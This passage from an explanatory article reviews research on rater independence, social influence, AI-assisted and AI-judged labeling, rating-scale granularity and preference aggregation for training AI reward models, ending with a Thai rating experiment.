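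The music experiments are weaker evidence about paid raters' marks than about popularity on a website, because visitors to the music site chose what to listen to, while raters who must mark every item they receive have no such choice. Popularity strongly affected what visitors chose. In the second experiment, people in the influence worlds had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song, against about 5% for one in the middle of the ranking. Their verdicts changed much less. They downloaded a song after 40% of listens, compared with 38% in the independent group, and gave an average of 3.31 stars, compared with 3.22. Even these gaps may be partly due to the groups listening to different songs. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and concluded that influence affected which songs people sampled,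 but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

False popularity can also become real. *Leading the Herd astray* (2008) reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers, partway through, began showing the songs' popularity in reverse. Most songs then came to hold the standing they had been falsely given, though the very best ones eventually recovered.

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) studied users of MovieLens, a site that predicts how much each user will like a film. The researchers displayed predictions while users were rating films, and made some of them deliberately inaccurate. Users' ratings moved towards the displayed number whether or not it was accurate. Users could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions, but their ratings were still affected.

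The same study asked users to rate films they had rated before. According to a lecture summary from the University of Michigan, about 60% of the new ratings matched the old ones, and the figure rose when users saw an accurate prediction. A developer who used repeated ratings to check how settled people's views are could easily mistake that rise for a sign of more settled views. Seeing the prediction reminds people of the rating they would be expected to give, which makes their answers more consistent without making their views more settled.

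Later laboratory work found the effect immediately after people had watched or read something, while their impressions were fresh. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three experiments, two of them with television programmes, in which the researchers raised or lowered the system's predicted ratings. People's own ratings moved in the same direction, roughly in proportion to the change. The effect varied with how reliable people believed the system to be, so seeing a number can't fully explain it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out that the distorted ratings then go back into the system as new data, which makes its estimates of what users like less accurate.

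In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how a single early vote affects later ones. Over five months, they took just over 100,000 new comments on a news site and gave some one artificial positive vote, others one negative vote and the rest none. The first person to see a comment with the artificial positive vote was 32% more likely to vote for it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. The herding varied by topic and was strong in politics.

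A larger K could not have corrected the positive bias, because the extra voters added to it. An average over comments that had each received one random early vote, positive or negative, could still be biased, because only the negative error tends to disappear.

The size and even the direction of these effects depend on the site. Glenski and Weninger (2017) ran a similar experiment on the discussion site Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. An artificial positive vote raised the final rating of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. Negative votes lowered the final ratings of both, by 5% for posts and 37% for comments. There is good evidence that visible votes distort later ones, but developers have no stable correction to apply afterwards.

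### When sharing answers helps

Some of the best-known evidence against showing raters each other's answers comes from questions of fact. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of certain crimes. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. Those who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

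In a published reply, Farrell (2011) used the same data to show that individuals' estimates had improved. Both findings can be true, because of an identity:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the individuals' estimates.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 60, 100 and 170, for an average of 110. If they share their estimates and each moves halfway towards the average, the estimates become 85, 105 and 140. The average squared error of the individuals falls from about 2,167 to 617, entirely because the variance has fallen. The group's average is still 110, so sharing helps someone who will rely on one member's answer but not someone who will average all three.

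The loss is more serious with preferences, because how much people's views vary is part of what the developer is trying to measure, and the exchange removes that variation.

The Delphi method is an older and more controlled way of sharing answers. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and then answer again, usually without learning who said what. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early use at the RAND Corporation, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Over five rounds, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to about two. Nobody knew the correct answer, so this convergence does not prove that the estimates were accurate.

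Kagrecha and colleagues accept that methods like Delphi can be highly effective. They also mention prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, where people revise their estimates as news or prices change. They had each person rate an item only once because repeated rounds are costly and sometimes impractical, and because a single round made it easier to study the effect of the scale. These are reasons of convenience and don't count against using Delphi for questions of fact.

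Newer experiments suggest that the outcome depends on who can influence whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, had 1,360 people estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal. In each group that shared information, forty people first answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people connected to them. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate, because people with poor first estimates tended to revise them more, which gave people with better estimates more influence on the result. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only if that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the true value.

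Face-to-face discussion can do even better. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018, *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the first answers.

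This result is possible because discussion can improve the answers. One member may know the height of a similar building, for example, and the others can use that knowledge. The groups also worked separately, so their errors were independent of each other. The effective-number formula seems to rule the result out because it counts the members of a group that reaches consensus as one and takes the quality of each answer as given.

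| Experiment | What people judged | Did the researchers have independent answers? | What sharing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | Songs, a preference | Yes, from a separate group | Made success more unequal and less predictable |
| Cosley and colleagues | Films, a preference | Only partly, as the site normally shows predictions | Moved ratings towards the displayed number |
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments, a preference | No, but they left some comments unaltered | Raised ratings after a false positive vote |
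| Lorenz and colleagues | Facts | Yes, in the first round | Reduced variety without improving the group's estimate |
| Dalkey and Helmer | A quantity with no known answer | Yes, in the first round | Narrowed the range |
| Becker and colleagues | Facts | Yes, in the first round | Improved the average in evenly connected groups |
| Navajas and colleagues | Facts | Yes, before the debates | Improved the average |

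In every study where sharing improved accuracy, the questions were about facts and the researchers collected independent answers first. The evidence that groups can reason well therefore does not support showing raters one another's ratings from the start.

A developer may still want to know what people prefer after discussion. Someone who learns that an answer contains a dangerous mistake may rightly stop liking it. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of the public answers questions before and after discussing an issue with access to information. The second set of answers estimates what the population would think if everyone had taken part in such a discussion, rather than what it thinks now. A developer has to decide which of the two a model should learn.

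### Dependence without contact

Raters who never see each other's answers can still make the same errors because they follow the same instructions. Kagrecha and colleagues told their forty recruits to give a neutral score of 0 to no more than about a tenth of the questions, and rejected the data of the one person who ignored the limit. The rule discourages people from clicking through without thinking. But someone who was neutral on a quarter of the 1,020 items would have had to take sides on at least 150 of them, and slight wording cues could push many people toward the same side. The rule also keeps the average share of neutral answers in the dataset to about a tenth at most, even if the population is indifferent more often.

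The same instructions told people to imagine any relevant experience they lacked, such as having children, and different people may imagine the same stereotype. Most of the recruits were also students and freelancers from one online community, so their ratings could differ from the views of Thai people in general in the same ways. Although the forty people answered separately, they are not independent draws from the Thai population because they don't represent it.

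In factual tasks, developers create some of this dependence on purpose. For *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026), trained raters identified signals such as hesitation and scepticism in recorded conversations. At least three raters marked each expert-labelled clip, using the same written guide. Before starting, each rater had labelled practice videos that an expert reviewed. If no other rater marked the same or a related signal, the mark went to an internal expert. The researchers also added votes from untrained people to some videos, but counted them only where a trained rater had marked the same or a related signal.

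Shared training is a sensible way to get raters to apply one definition consistently, which was the aim, but an omission in the guide can lead all of them to miss the same thing. Crowd votes could confirm the trained raters' view or add weight to it, but could never show that all of them had missed something. These votes affected only about 7% of the expert-labelled video. In an audit, the expert review left between 69% and 93% of the marks unchanged, so it probably contributed less to agreement than the guide and the practice videos did.

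How the raters' marks are combined also matters. Ravi and colleagues weight a signal marked by n raters at 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, where a is the raters' average confidence, from 0.33 for low to 1 for high. Three raters with low confidence give a weight of 0.70. This formula treats the raters' chances of being right as independent. If the three shared enough training to count as only two independent raters, it would give 0.55.

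Adjudication meetings, where raters discuss a disputed item until they agree, make the raters' final marks completely dependent. Suppose three raters give an answer a 2, a 4 and a 5, then settle on a 4. If the developer stores three 4s, the dataset shows perfect agreement, but the correlation between the stored marks is 1, so they count as one rater. The discussion may have produced a better judgment, but anyone who reads the dataset later can't tell how far apart the raters were.

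A person who rates the same item under two accounts provides only a little more information than one who rates it once. If a person's two ratings of the example answer correlate at 0.6, forty ratings from twenty people count as 40 / 1.6 = 25 independent ratings. Another problem arises when one person rates many items, because their leniency makes the errors correlated across items.

AI suggestions are another source of shared error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people gave more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident. People accepted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models also appeared to perform better when tested against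 the assisted labels.

Adomavicius and colleagues describe the same circular process for recommendations, with film predictions instead of AI models. A model's suggestion is also more harmful than one person's early mark in that everyone who rates the item sees it, and the same model may make the same kind of mistake on thousands of other items. A developer who collects forty assisted ratings per item would get a precise estimate of what people say after seeing the model's suggestion, which may differ from what they would have said without it.

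Raters may use AI without being asked to. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarising task. Rating on a scale takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use one, but language models have become far easier to use since then.

Some developers replace human raters with AI judges and ask several models to rate each item. Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but large and accurate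 models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Both studies used models that are now outdated, so their exact figures may no longer apply. But ten AI judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as only 1.8 independent judges, and a hundred count as fewer than two. Asking the same model repeatedly is likely to add even less than asking different models.

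*Social Signal Bench* also shows how one AI rater can affect a whole dataset. About half of its public video training hours carry labels from a single "teacher" model. The teacher labeled 19% of its clips as having no signal, while human experts labeled 37% of theirs that way. The two sets of clips came from different videos, which may explain the gap. If the teacher instead labels signals too often, that bias affects all 3,480 of its clips, and adding more clips would not reduce it.

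A more basic objection to using AI judges to learn a group's preferences is that, even if their errors were independent, they are not members of the group. They can at best predict what members would say, and a developer needs independent human ratings to check those predictions.

### How to collect independent ratings

People should give their first answer before they see anyone else's mark, a running average, an AI suggestion or a predicted rating, and the developer should then lock that answer. This takes almost no extra effort online. It also leaves other uses possible, since a developer can ask people to discuss an item later but can't make them forget what they have seen. MovieLens ratings don't meet this condition, which is why Kagrecha and colleagues rejected them despite the many ratings per film.

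Each rater should see the items in a different random order. If everyone sees a superb answer just before a mediocre one, the contrast may lower all their marks for the second. With separate random orders, such effects still add noise but no longer shift everyone's marks in the same direction. In comparisons, the developer should also vary which answer appears first. Salganik and colleagues took the same precaution in their first experiment, showing each visitor a different arrangement of songs so that no song always had the best place on the screen.

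If discussion is useful, it should happen after raters have given their first marks, and the dataset should keep both rounds. Each record should include the first mark, the revised mark, the rater's discussion group and whatever the rater saw between the two marks. A developer can then use the first marks to estimate the population distribution and the revised ones to study how discussion changes people's views. An adjudicated verdict should have its own column and never overwrite the marks that led to it.

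Discussion groups should stay apart from one another, because the comparison between groups shows how much influence there was. Take four separate groups of ten people who rate the example answer. If everyone were independent, the groups' averages would typically differ from the population mean by 0.41 points. If they differ by 0.7 points instead, then

0.7² = 1.65ρ + 1.65(1 − ρ)/10,

which gives a correlation of about 0.22. One item with four groups gives only a rough value, so a developer should pool the calculation over many items. At that correlation, the four groups together count as about 13 independent raters. A single group of forty with the same correlation would count as four. Salganik and Watts saw the same advantage in their music data, where a song's average success over eight separate worlds was closely related to its appeal among independent listeners, although its success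 in any one world was not a reliable guide.

Comparing groups of raters can't reveal an error that all the groups share, such as one caused by the instructions or by a suggestion that everyone saw. To find such errors, the developer has to vary the source by giving randomly chosen raters a differently worded guide or no suggestion. The raters who saw no suggestion can also provide answers uninfluenced by one, which the other raters can no longer give.

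## How many points a rating scale should have

Raters who answer separately still have to fit their opinions to the scale. If the scale has only a few points, people with quite different views give the same mark, but if it has very many, raters have to make distinctions they may not be able to make reliably.

### What a yes-or-no question hides

The abortion and traffic policies that Kagrecha and colleagues imagined each have 60% approval. Suppose the whole population rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), with these invented results:

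| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 35% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 45% | 3.3 | 60% |
| Traffic | 0% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 3.3 | 60% |

The last column shows how many people would say yes to a yes-or-no question if those in the middle split evenly. Four-fifths of the population feel strongly about the abortion policy, compared with only a tenth for the traffic policy.

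With a yes-or-no question, each rater has a 0.6 probability of approving each policy, so adding raters would not help to tell the policies apart. With the five-point scale, one mark is often enough. Guessing abortion for a 1 or a 5 and traffic for a 2, 3 or 4 would be right 85% of the time. But the two policies have the same mean mark, so a developer who stores only the average still can't tell them apart.

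### Where the gains level off

Each point added to a scale helps less than the one before. Suppose raters have an exact opinion in mind and choose the nearest point on the scale. If the points are a distance w apart, rounding adds a variance of about w²/12. On a five-point scale w is 1, so rounding adds about 0.08, or 5% of the variance of 1.65 in the ratings of the example answer from earlier sections. Over the same range, rounding's share would be about 20% with three points, 2% with seven, and less than 1% with eleven. The rest of the variance comes from disagreement and momentary error, which a finer scale does not remove.

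Rounding matters more when people nearly agree. If everyone thinks an answer deserves 3.4, all forty raters give it a 3 on a five-point scale, and asking more people doesn't change the average of 3.0.

Psychologists and market researchers have looked for the best number of points for about a century. Green and Rao (1970) simulated ratings, varying the number of scales and the number of points on each, and checked how well they could recover the original information. According to Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Green and Rao got the best results with six or seven points and gained little from more.

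Preston and Colman then tested real raters, asking 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited on eleven scales in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. Participants also rated each scale from 0 to 100.

| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two occasions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
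| Easy to use | 79 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 77 | 74 |
| Quick to use | 87 | 87 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 78 | 71 |
| Let me express my feelings | 18 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 76 | 73 | 79 |

The differences in reliability are small, and many could be due to chance. People's opinions of the scales differed much more. They felt that two or three points gave them far too little room to express their views, but they found 101 points slow and awkward to use. The comparison is a little unfair to the 101-point scale, because it required people to write down a number instead of circling one.

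In a larger experiment, reported in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), 1,358 students each completed a personality questionnaire in only one format, with either a slider or between 2 and 11 options. Scales with two to five options were less precise, and going beyond six brought no advantage.

Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, found a more mixed result with 3,434 Taiwanese pupils, who answered questions about their career interests in ten formats, from five points to a slider. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For interest in practical work, it rose from 0.63 with five points to 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine. It then stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 up to twenty points, but reached 0.84 with 101 points and with the slider. The researchers judged that the gains began to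 slow at seven to eight points.

Rounding does not easily explain the late rise. In a simulation of an 11-question test in the same study, reliability was 0.81 with three points, 0.848 with seven and 0.856 with a continuous scale. Finer answers alone should therefore have added about 0.01 beyond seven points, but the observed rise was 0.11. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues assigned formats to whole classes, and the classes may have differed from one another. Another is that some pupils habitually dragged the slider to the ends. This habit makes a pupil's answers consistent with one another, which can be mistaken for reliability.

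This second possibility matters because AI developers measure answers rather than people. They add up many people's ratings of one answer, so a person's stable rating habit is noise. In a psychological test, which adds up one person's ratings over many questions, the same habit can look like a trait.

The loss from coarse scales also depends on how researchers measure it. Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, gave a personality questionnaire to two samples of 893 and 1,213 people. The usual measure of reliability was generally lower with fewer points, but an "ordinal" version of it showed no such difference. *How Does the Number of Response Options Impact the Psychometric Properties* reports much the same result from three experiments with a self-esteem questionnaire. The ordinal version estimates how reliable people's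 underlying opinions would be if the researcher could observe them without the rounding. A developer has only the rounded marks, so the usual measure is more relevant. Rakhshani and colleagues also found that with two or three options, more people got the highest or lowest possible score, which hides any further differences between them.

Seven to eleven points is a sensible choice for most ratings. Using eleven adds little work for raters, and a developer can merge the points into five afterwards but can't recover the finer detail if raters only had five to choose from.

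### One person's 4 is another person's 2

People may not use every point on a scale. In three surveys with 975 respondents, MeasuringU's *Do People Use All Response Options* found that each sample used nearly every point, although individuals did not. Ratings of chatbot answers can also bunch together. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate answers from an early language model from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the ratings were above 4. Both answers received the same rating in 41% of the pairs compared, whereas only 14% would have tied if raters had spread their ratings evenly and at random. Some of these ties are genuine, since the same model wrote both answers.

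Another problem is that the steps on a scale may be unequal. Suppose one answer gets three 3s and another gets a 1, a 4 and a 5. The second has the higher average, 3.33 against 3. But if raters feel that the step from 1 to 2 is large and the steps near the top are small, the five points might stand for 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5. The averages are then 4 for the first answer and 3.5 for the second, which reverses the order. *Choosing Response Categories for Summated Rating Scales* (1976) warned that researchers often pick answer labels arbitrarily and assume the steps between them are equal. It measured where 107 students placed common labels so that others could choose evenly spaced ones. The cumulative shares described earlier avoid this problem, because the share of people who give a 3 or less doesn't depend on the distance between a 3 and a 4.

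Even with good labels, people may still use the scale differently. Ana might give a decent answer a 4 and Ben might give it a 2, even if they like it equally. Three corrections are common.

| Correction | What the developer keeps | What the data must contain | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring by rater | Each mark minus that person's average | Several marks per person, on randomly assigned items | Real differences in how much people like the answers overall |
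| Ordinal model with personal thresholds | An estimate of each item's appeal and each person's thresholds | Many marks per person across the scale, and items in common between people | Little, if the model fits |
| Ranking within a rater | Only the order of each person's marks | At least two different marks per person | The size of the gaps |

Centring is the simplest correction, but it misleads when people rate different kinds of items. If Ana receives only excellent answers and Ben only poor ones, subtracting each person's average makes the two sets look equally good. Centring also requires enough marks from each person to estimate their average. If a person's marks have a standard deviation of 1.28 points, the average of ten marks has a standard error of 0.40, and centring adds that error to all of the person's marks.

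An ordinal model treats each mark as the result of crossing thresholds. Write q for an item's appeal and c for the level at which a particular rater goes above a 3. A common version is

P(mark above 3) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − q)).

If the answer's appeal is 1, Ana's threshold is 0 and Ben's is 2, then Ana rates it above 3 with probability 0.73 and Ben with probability 0.27. The steps don't have to be equal, because the model estimates a separate threshold for each one, which makes four thresholds per person on a five-point scale and ten on an eleven-point scale. A dozen ratings from one person are too few to estimate ten thresholds, so in practice the developer has to assume that people's thresholds are similar.

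Converting each rater's scores into a ranking makes the weakest assumptions. If Ana gives one answer a 4 and another a 2, the developer concludes only that she likes the first more. A person who rates only one item provides no information under this method.

Wang and Shah (2018) showed in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that a developer can get reliable information from ratings beyond these within-person rankings, even when people use a scale in completely arbitrary ways. They considered two items, one better than the other, and two raters who each score one item, assigned at random. The raters may use the scale however they like, as long as each would give the better item a higher score. Since nobody rates both items, there are no within-person rankings, and a method that relies on them can only guess at random which item is better.

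Suppose Ana would give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, while the stricter Ben would give them a 2 and a 1. If each rates one answer, assigned at random, always choosing the answer with the higher mark is no better than flipping a coin. It is right when Ana rates A and Ben rates B (5 against 1), and wrong when they swap (2 against 4). Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-marked answer with a probability that grows with the gap between the marks. That probability is (1 + g)/2, where g is the gap divided by the largest possible gap. With marks of 5 and 1, g is 1, so the rule always picks A, correctly. With marks of 2 and 4, g is 0.5, so the rule picks A a quarter of the time. Overall, it is right 62.5% of the time.

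The rule beats a coin for any two such raters, because the chance of being right works out as

1/2 + (Ana's gap + Ben's gap)/4,

where each person's gap is the difference between the marks they would give to A and to B, as a fraction of the scale. Both gaps are positive by assumption. On a coarse scale, however, Ana might give both answers a 4 and Ben might give both a 2, and the advantage disappears. The result also requires raters to agree on which answer is better, so it applies to matters of taste only where they do. Its practical gain is modest, but it shows that marks from different people can contain usable information even when nobody knows how each person uses the scale.

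### Learning how strongly people prefer an answer

Fine scales appeal to developers of AI systems because they can show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. To choose well, it needs data on how much better or worse people consider each outcome. Data on the strength of preferences also helps a model generalise. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody compared those two.

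Earlier experiments found gains from graded feedback. Kagrecha and colleagues cite Wilde and colleagues (2021), who learned more accurate reward functions from nearly continuous feedback than from binary choices, and Yu and colleagues (2023), who achieved higher rewards with an eleven-point scale than with binary feedback.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that asking raters how strong their preference is takes extra effort and that people may misjudge it. Their method instead uses indirect signs, such as how quickly a rater chose. A fast choice often indicates a strong preference, but some people are fast at everything, so the method compares response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. It orders each group from the fastest choice to the slowest, adds a fixed score of zero at the end, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

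Suppose Ana makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the reward model currently gives the chosen answers leads of 1.7 and 0.5 over the rejected ones. The probability of her order is the chance of picking the fast choice from all three entries, then the slow choice from the two that remain:

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42.

The loss, again the negative logarithm, is 0.87. If the leads were swapped, with 0.5 for the fast choice and 1.7 for the slow one, the loss would be 1.76. Training therefore favours a larger lead where Ana chose quickly. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.64 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how long she took. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes e^d / (e^d + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix comparisons that have a measure of strength with others that don't.

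In tests on simulated data, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times. But they had generated the times from the true strength of preference, whereas real raters also take longer when an answer is long or they are interrupted. Ratings on a scale could replace response times as the signal. A developer could place Ana's "much better" above her "slightly better" without assuming that Ben means the same by either phrase.

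*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) also relies on order, but uses ratings of single items, in this case the movements of simulated robots. An earlier method assigned each rating a fixed range of reward and pulled every item towards the middle of its range, so all behaviours rated "good" ended up with similar scores. The new method draws one item from each rating level, ranks the items by the model's predicted reward and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If items rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Any reward function that puts the levels in the right order has no penalty, however far apart it places them. The number of levels can change during training, for example when a rater wants to distinguish between several kinds of bad behaviour.

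This removes the need for equal steps but does not by itself correct for differences between raters. The method's mathematical guarantees assume a single reward function and ratings without error. If a developer pooled Ana's and Ben's ratings, a decent answer that Ben gave a 2 would rank below an equally good one that Ana gave a 4. The developer could avoid that by drawing each set of items from one person's ratings, provided that person had used several levels.

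### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Comparative ratings avoid the problem of leniency, but they can't show that both answers are bad. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing. The choice matters partly because the two methods often give different preferences.

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of single answers and, separately, comparisons of the same answers in pairs, where people could also call a pair equal. They checked across 500 pairs whether people chose the higher-rated answer.

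| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed on about 59% of pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other picked a winner, which is unsurprising when ratings are coarse and the answers are similar. The methods picked opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, which is still about a third of the pairs on which both picked a winner.

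The format does not explain all of this disagreement, because people disagree even when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring gives 63.1% for the table above, so ratings and comparisons agreed about as well as people who were all making comparisons. Both figures are not far above the roughly 56% that unrelated answers with the frequencies in the table would score.

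The close agreement between the two kinds of rating in NVIDIA's later data fits this explanation. But that agreement may be misleading, because the same raters gave both, and someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 will probably want the comparison to match.

The format itself might still affect people's judgments. When Bansal and colleagues asked raters to explain their marks, they found cases where a dense answer lost points when rated alone because it didn't follow the instructions, but won the comparison because the other answer seemed dull. To measure how common this is, a developer would need the same people to rate and compare the same answers on different days, and to repeat some of each task. If people contradicted themselves more often across the two tasks than within either one, the format would explain the extra contradictions.

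## How rater count and scale granularity work together

A rating on an eleven-point scale contains more information than a yes or no, but the extra detail is useful only if the method for combining several people's ratings preserves it. Kagrecha and colleagues compared two such methods, a form of averaging and a trained neural network, on scales of two, five and eleven points. The network needed far fewer raters than averaging did on the five- and eleven-point scales, but almost as many on the two-point scale.

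### Two ways to predict a population's ratings

Suppose K people have rated an item, and a developer wants to use their marks to predict the population distribution, expressed as the cumulative shares described earlier.

The simplest prediction is the raters' own cumulative shares, but with few raters these are often too extreme. If three people all give positive marks, the developer would predict that nobody in the population gives 0 or less. Regularised averaging reduces this problem by mixing the raters' shares with those of a typical item:

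Q(y) = γ × Q₀(y) + (1 − γ) × (share of the K raters who gave y or less).

Here Q(y) is the predicted share of the population at or below the score y, Q₀(y) is the average of that share over all items, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose 40% of people give a typical item a score of 0 or less, two of the three raters gave this item such a score, and γ is 0.4. The predicted share is then 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.56. Kagrecha and colleagues tried ten values of γ for each K and kept the best.

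The competing method is a small neural network that takes the K marks as input, but not the text of the question. It outputs a share for each score and adds these up, so its cumulative shares never fall from one point to the next. To train it, the developer needs some items that a second group of people has also rated. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the second group's cumulative shares well from the first group's marks. Each person's marks always go into the same input, so the network can learn that Ben is harsh or that Ana and Chloe usually agree.

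### Measuring the error of a predicted distribution

The usual penalty for a prediction on a rating scale is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual score, which ignores how far off the prediction was. Suppose the possible scores are −1, 0 and 1, and everyone gives a 1. One prediction puts 99% of people at 0, and another puts 99% at −1. Both put 0.5% at 1, so both have a penalty of −ln 0.005, or 5.30, although the first prediction is much closer.

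Kagrecha and colleagues therefore apply the logarithm to cumulative shares. If P(y) is the true share at or below y, then

loss = −1/(G − 1) × Σ [P(y) ln Q(y) + (1 − P(y)) ln(1 − Q(y))],

where the sum runs over every score except the highest, since everyone is at or below that one.

| | Share at −1, 0, 1 | Share at or below −1, 0 | Usual penalty | Loss on cumulative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
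| Truth | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First prediction | 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 0.005, 0.995 | 5.30 | 2.65 |
| Second prediction | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.99, 0.995 | 5.30 | 4.95 |

The first prediction is badly wrong about one cumulative share and the second about two. When people disagree, even a perfect prediction has a loss above zero, so the raw loss values are hard to interpret. The researchers instead asked how many raters the network needed to match the loss of regularised averaging.

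### The experiment in Thailand

The raters were the 39 Thai students and freelancers described earlier, recruited because no existing dataset was suitable. Kagrecha and colleagues had a language model write ten questions on each of 301 topics from the Pew Research Center's website. The model then scored the questions for clarity and relevance to Thailand, and the researchers kept the best thousand. One question is how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of different generations at holiday gatherings, rated from −5 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable). The model had also rated the topics beforehand, with instructions to give lower scores to any that required a religious or ideological position. This might have excluded the divisive abortion policy that the researchers use as an example.

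Twenty-two of the 1,020 items were repeats, and raters changed their answers to these by 1.54 points on average. The amount varied widely between raters. The middle half changed by between 1.04 and 1.84 points, the steadiest by 0.45 and the least steady by 4.18. Someone who picked among the eleven points at random would change by 3.64 points on average, so the least steady rater may not have been reading the questions. The researchers kept everyone's data regardless of these checks.

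They then randomly split the raters into twenty whose marks served as input and nineteen whose marks served as the target. To vary K, they put the twenty input raters in thirty random orders and used the first K in each. They trained the network on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every item.

The researchers simulated the two coarser scales. For the binary scale, they recorded only whether a mark was positive or negative, and randomly assigned neutral marks to one or the other. For the five-point scale, each new point had to cover 2.2 old ones, so they randomly divided the marks at some old points between two new ones. For example, a −3 became a −2 20% of the time and a −1 the other 80%.

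| Points on the scale | Fewer raters needed, all cumulative shares | Raters needed to match averaging over 18 | Fewer raters needed, share in favour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 6% | About 17 | About 6% |
| 5 | 44% | About 10 | 29% |
| 11 | 54% | About 8 | 36% |

The last column uses two losses that are closer to those in reward-model training and depend only on how many people are on the positive side of the scale. One leaves out neutral marks and the other counts each as half a vote, and the savings were about the same with both. A binary scale has only one share to predict, so the two kinds of saving are the same.

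All these figures come from a single division of the raters. If the nineteen target raters happened to be more generous than the other twenty, the network could learn to correct for the difference, while averaging could correct for it only partly, through Q₀. The published confidence intervals would not reveal this advantage because they cover different orders of the twenty raters but not different divisions. In practice, a developer might find this advantage useful. For example, if the nineteen were a careful sample of the population and the twenty were the people easiest to hire, the network would learn to predict the careful sample's ratings from those of the people hired.

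### Why exact scores help

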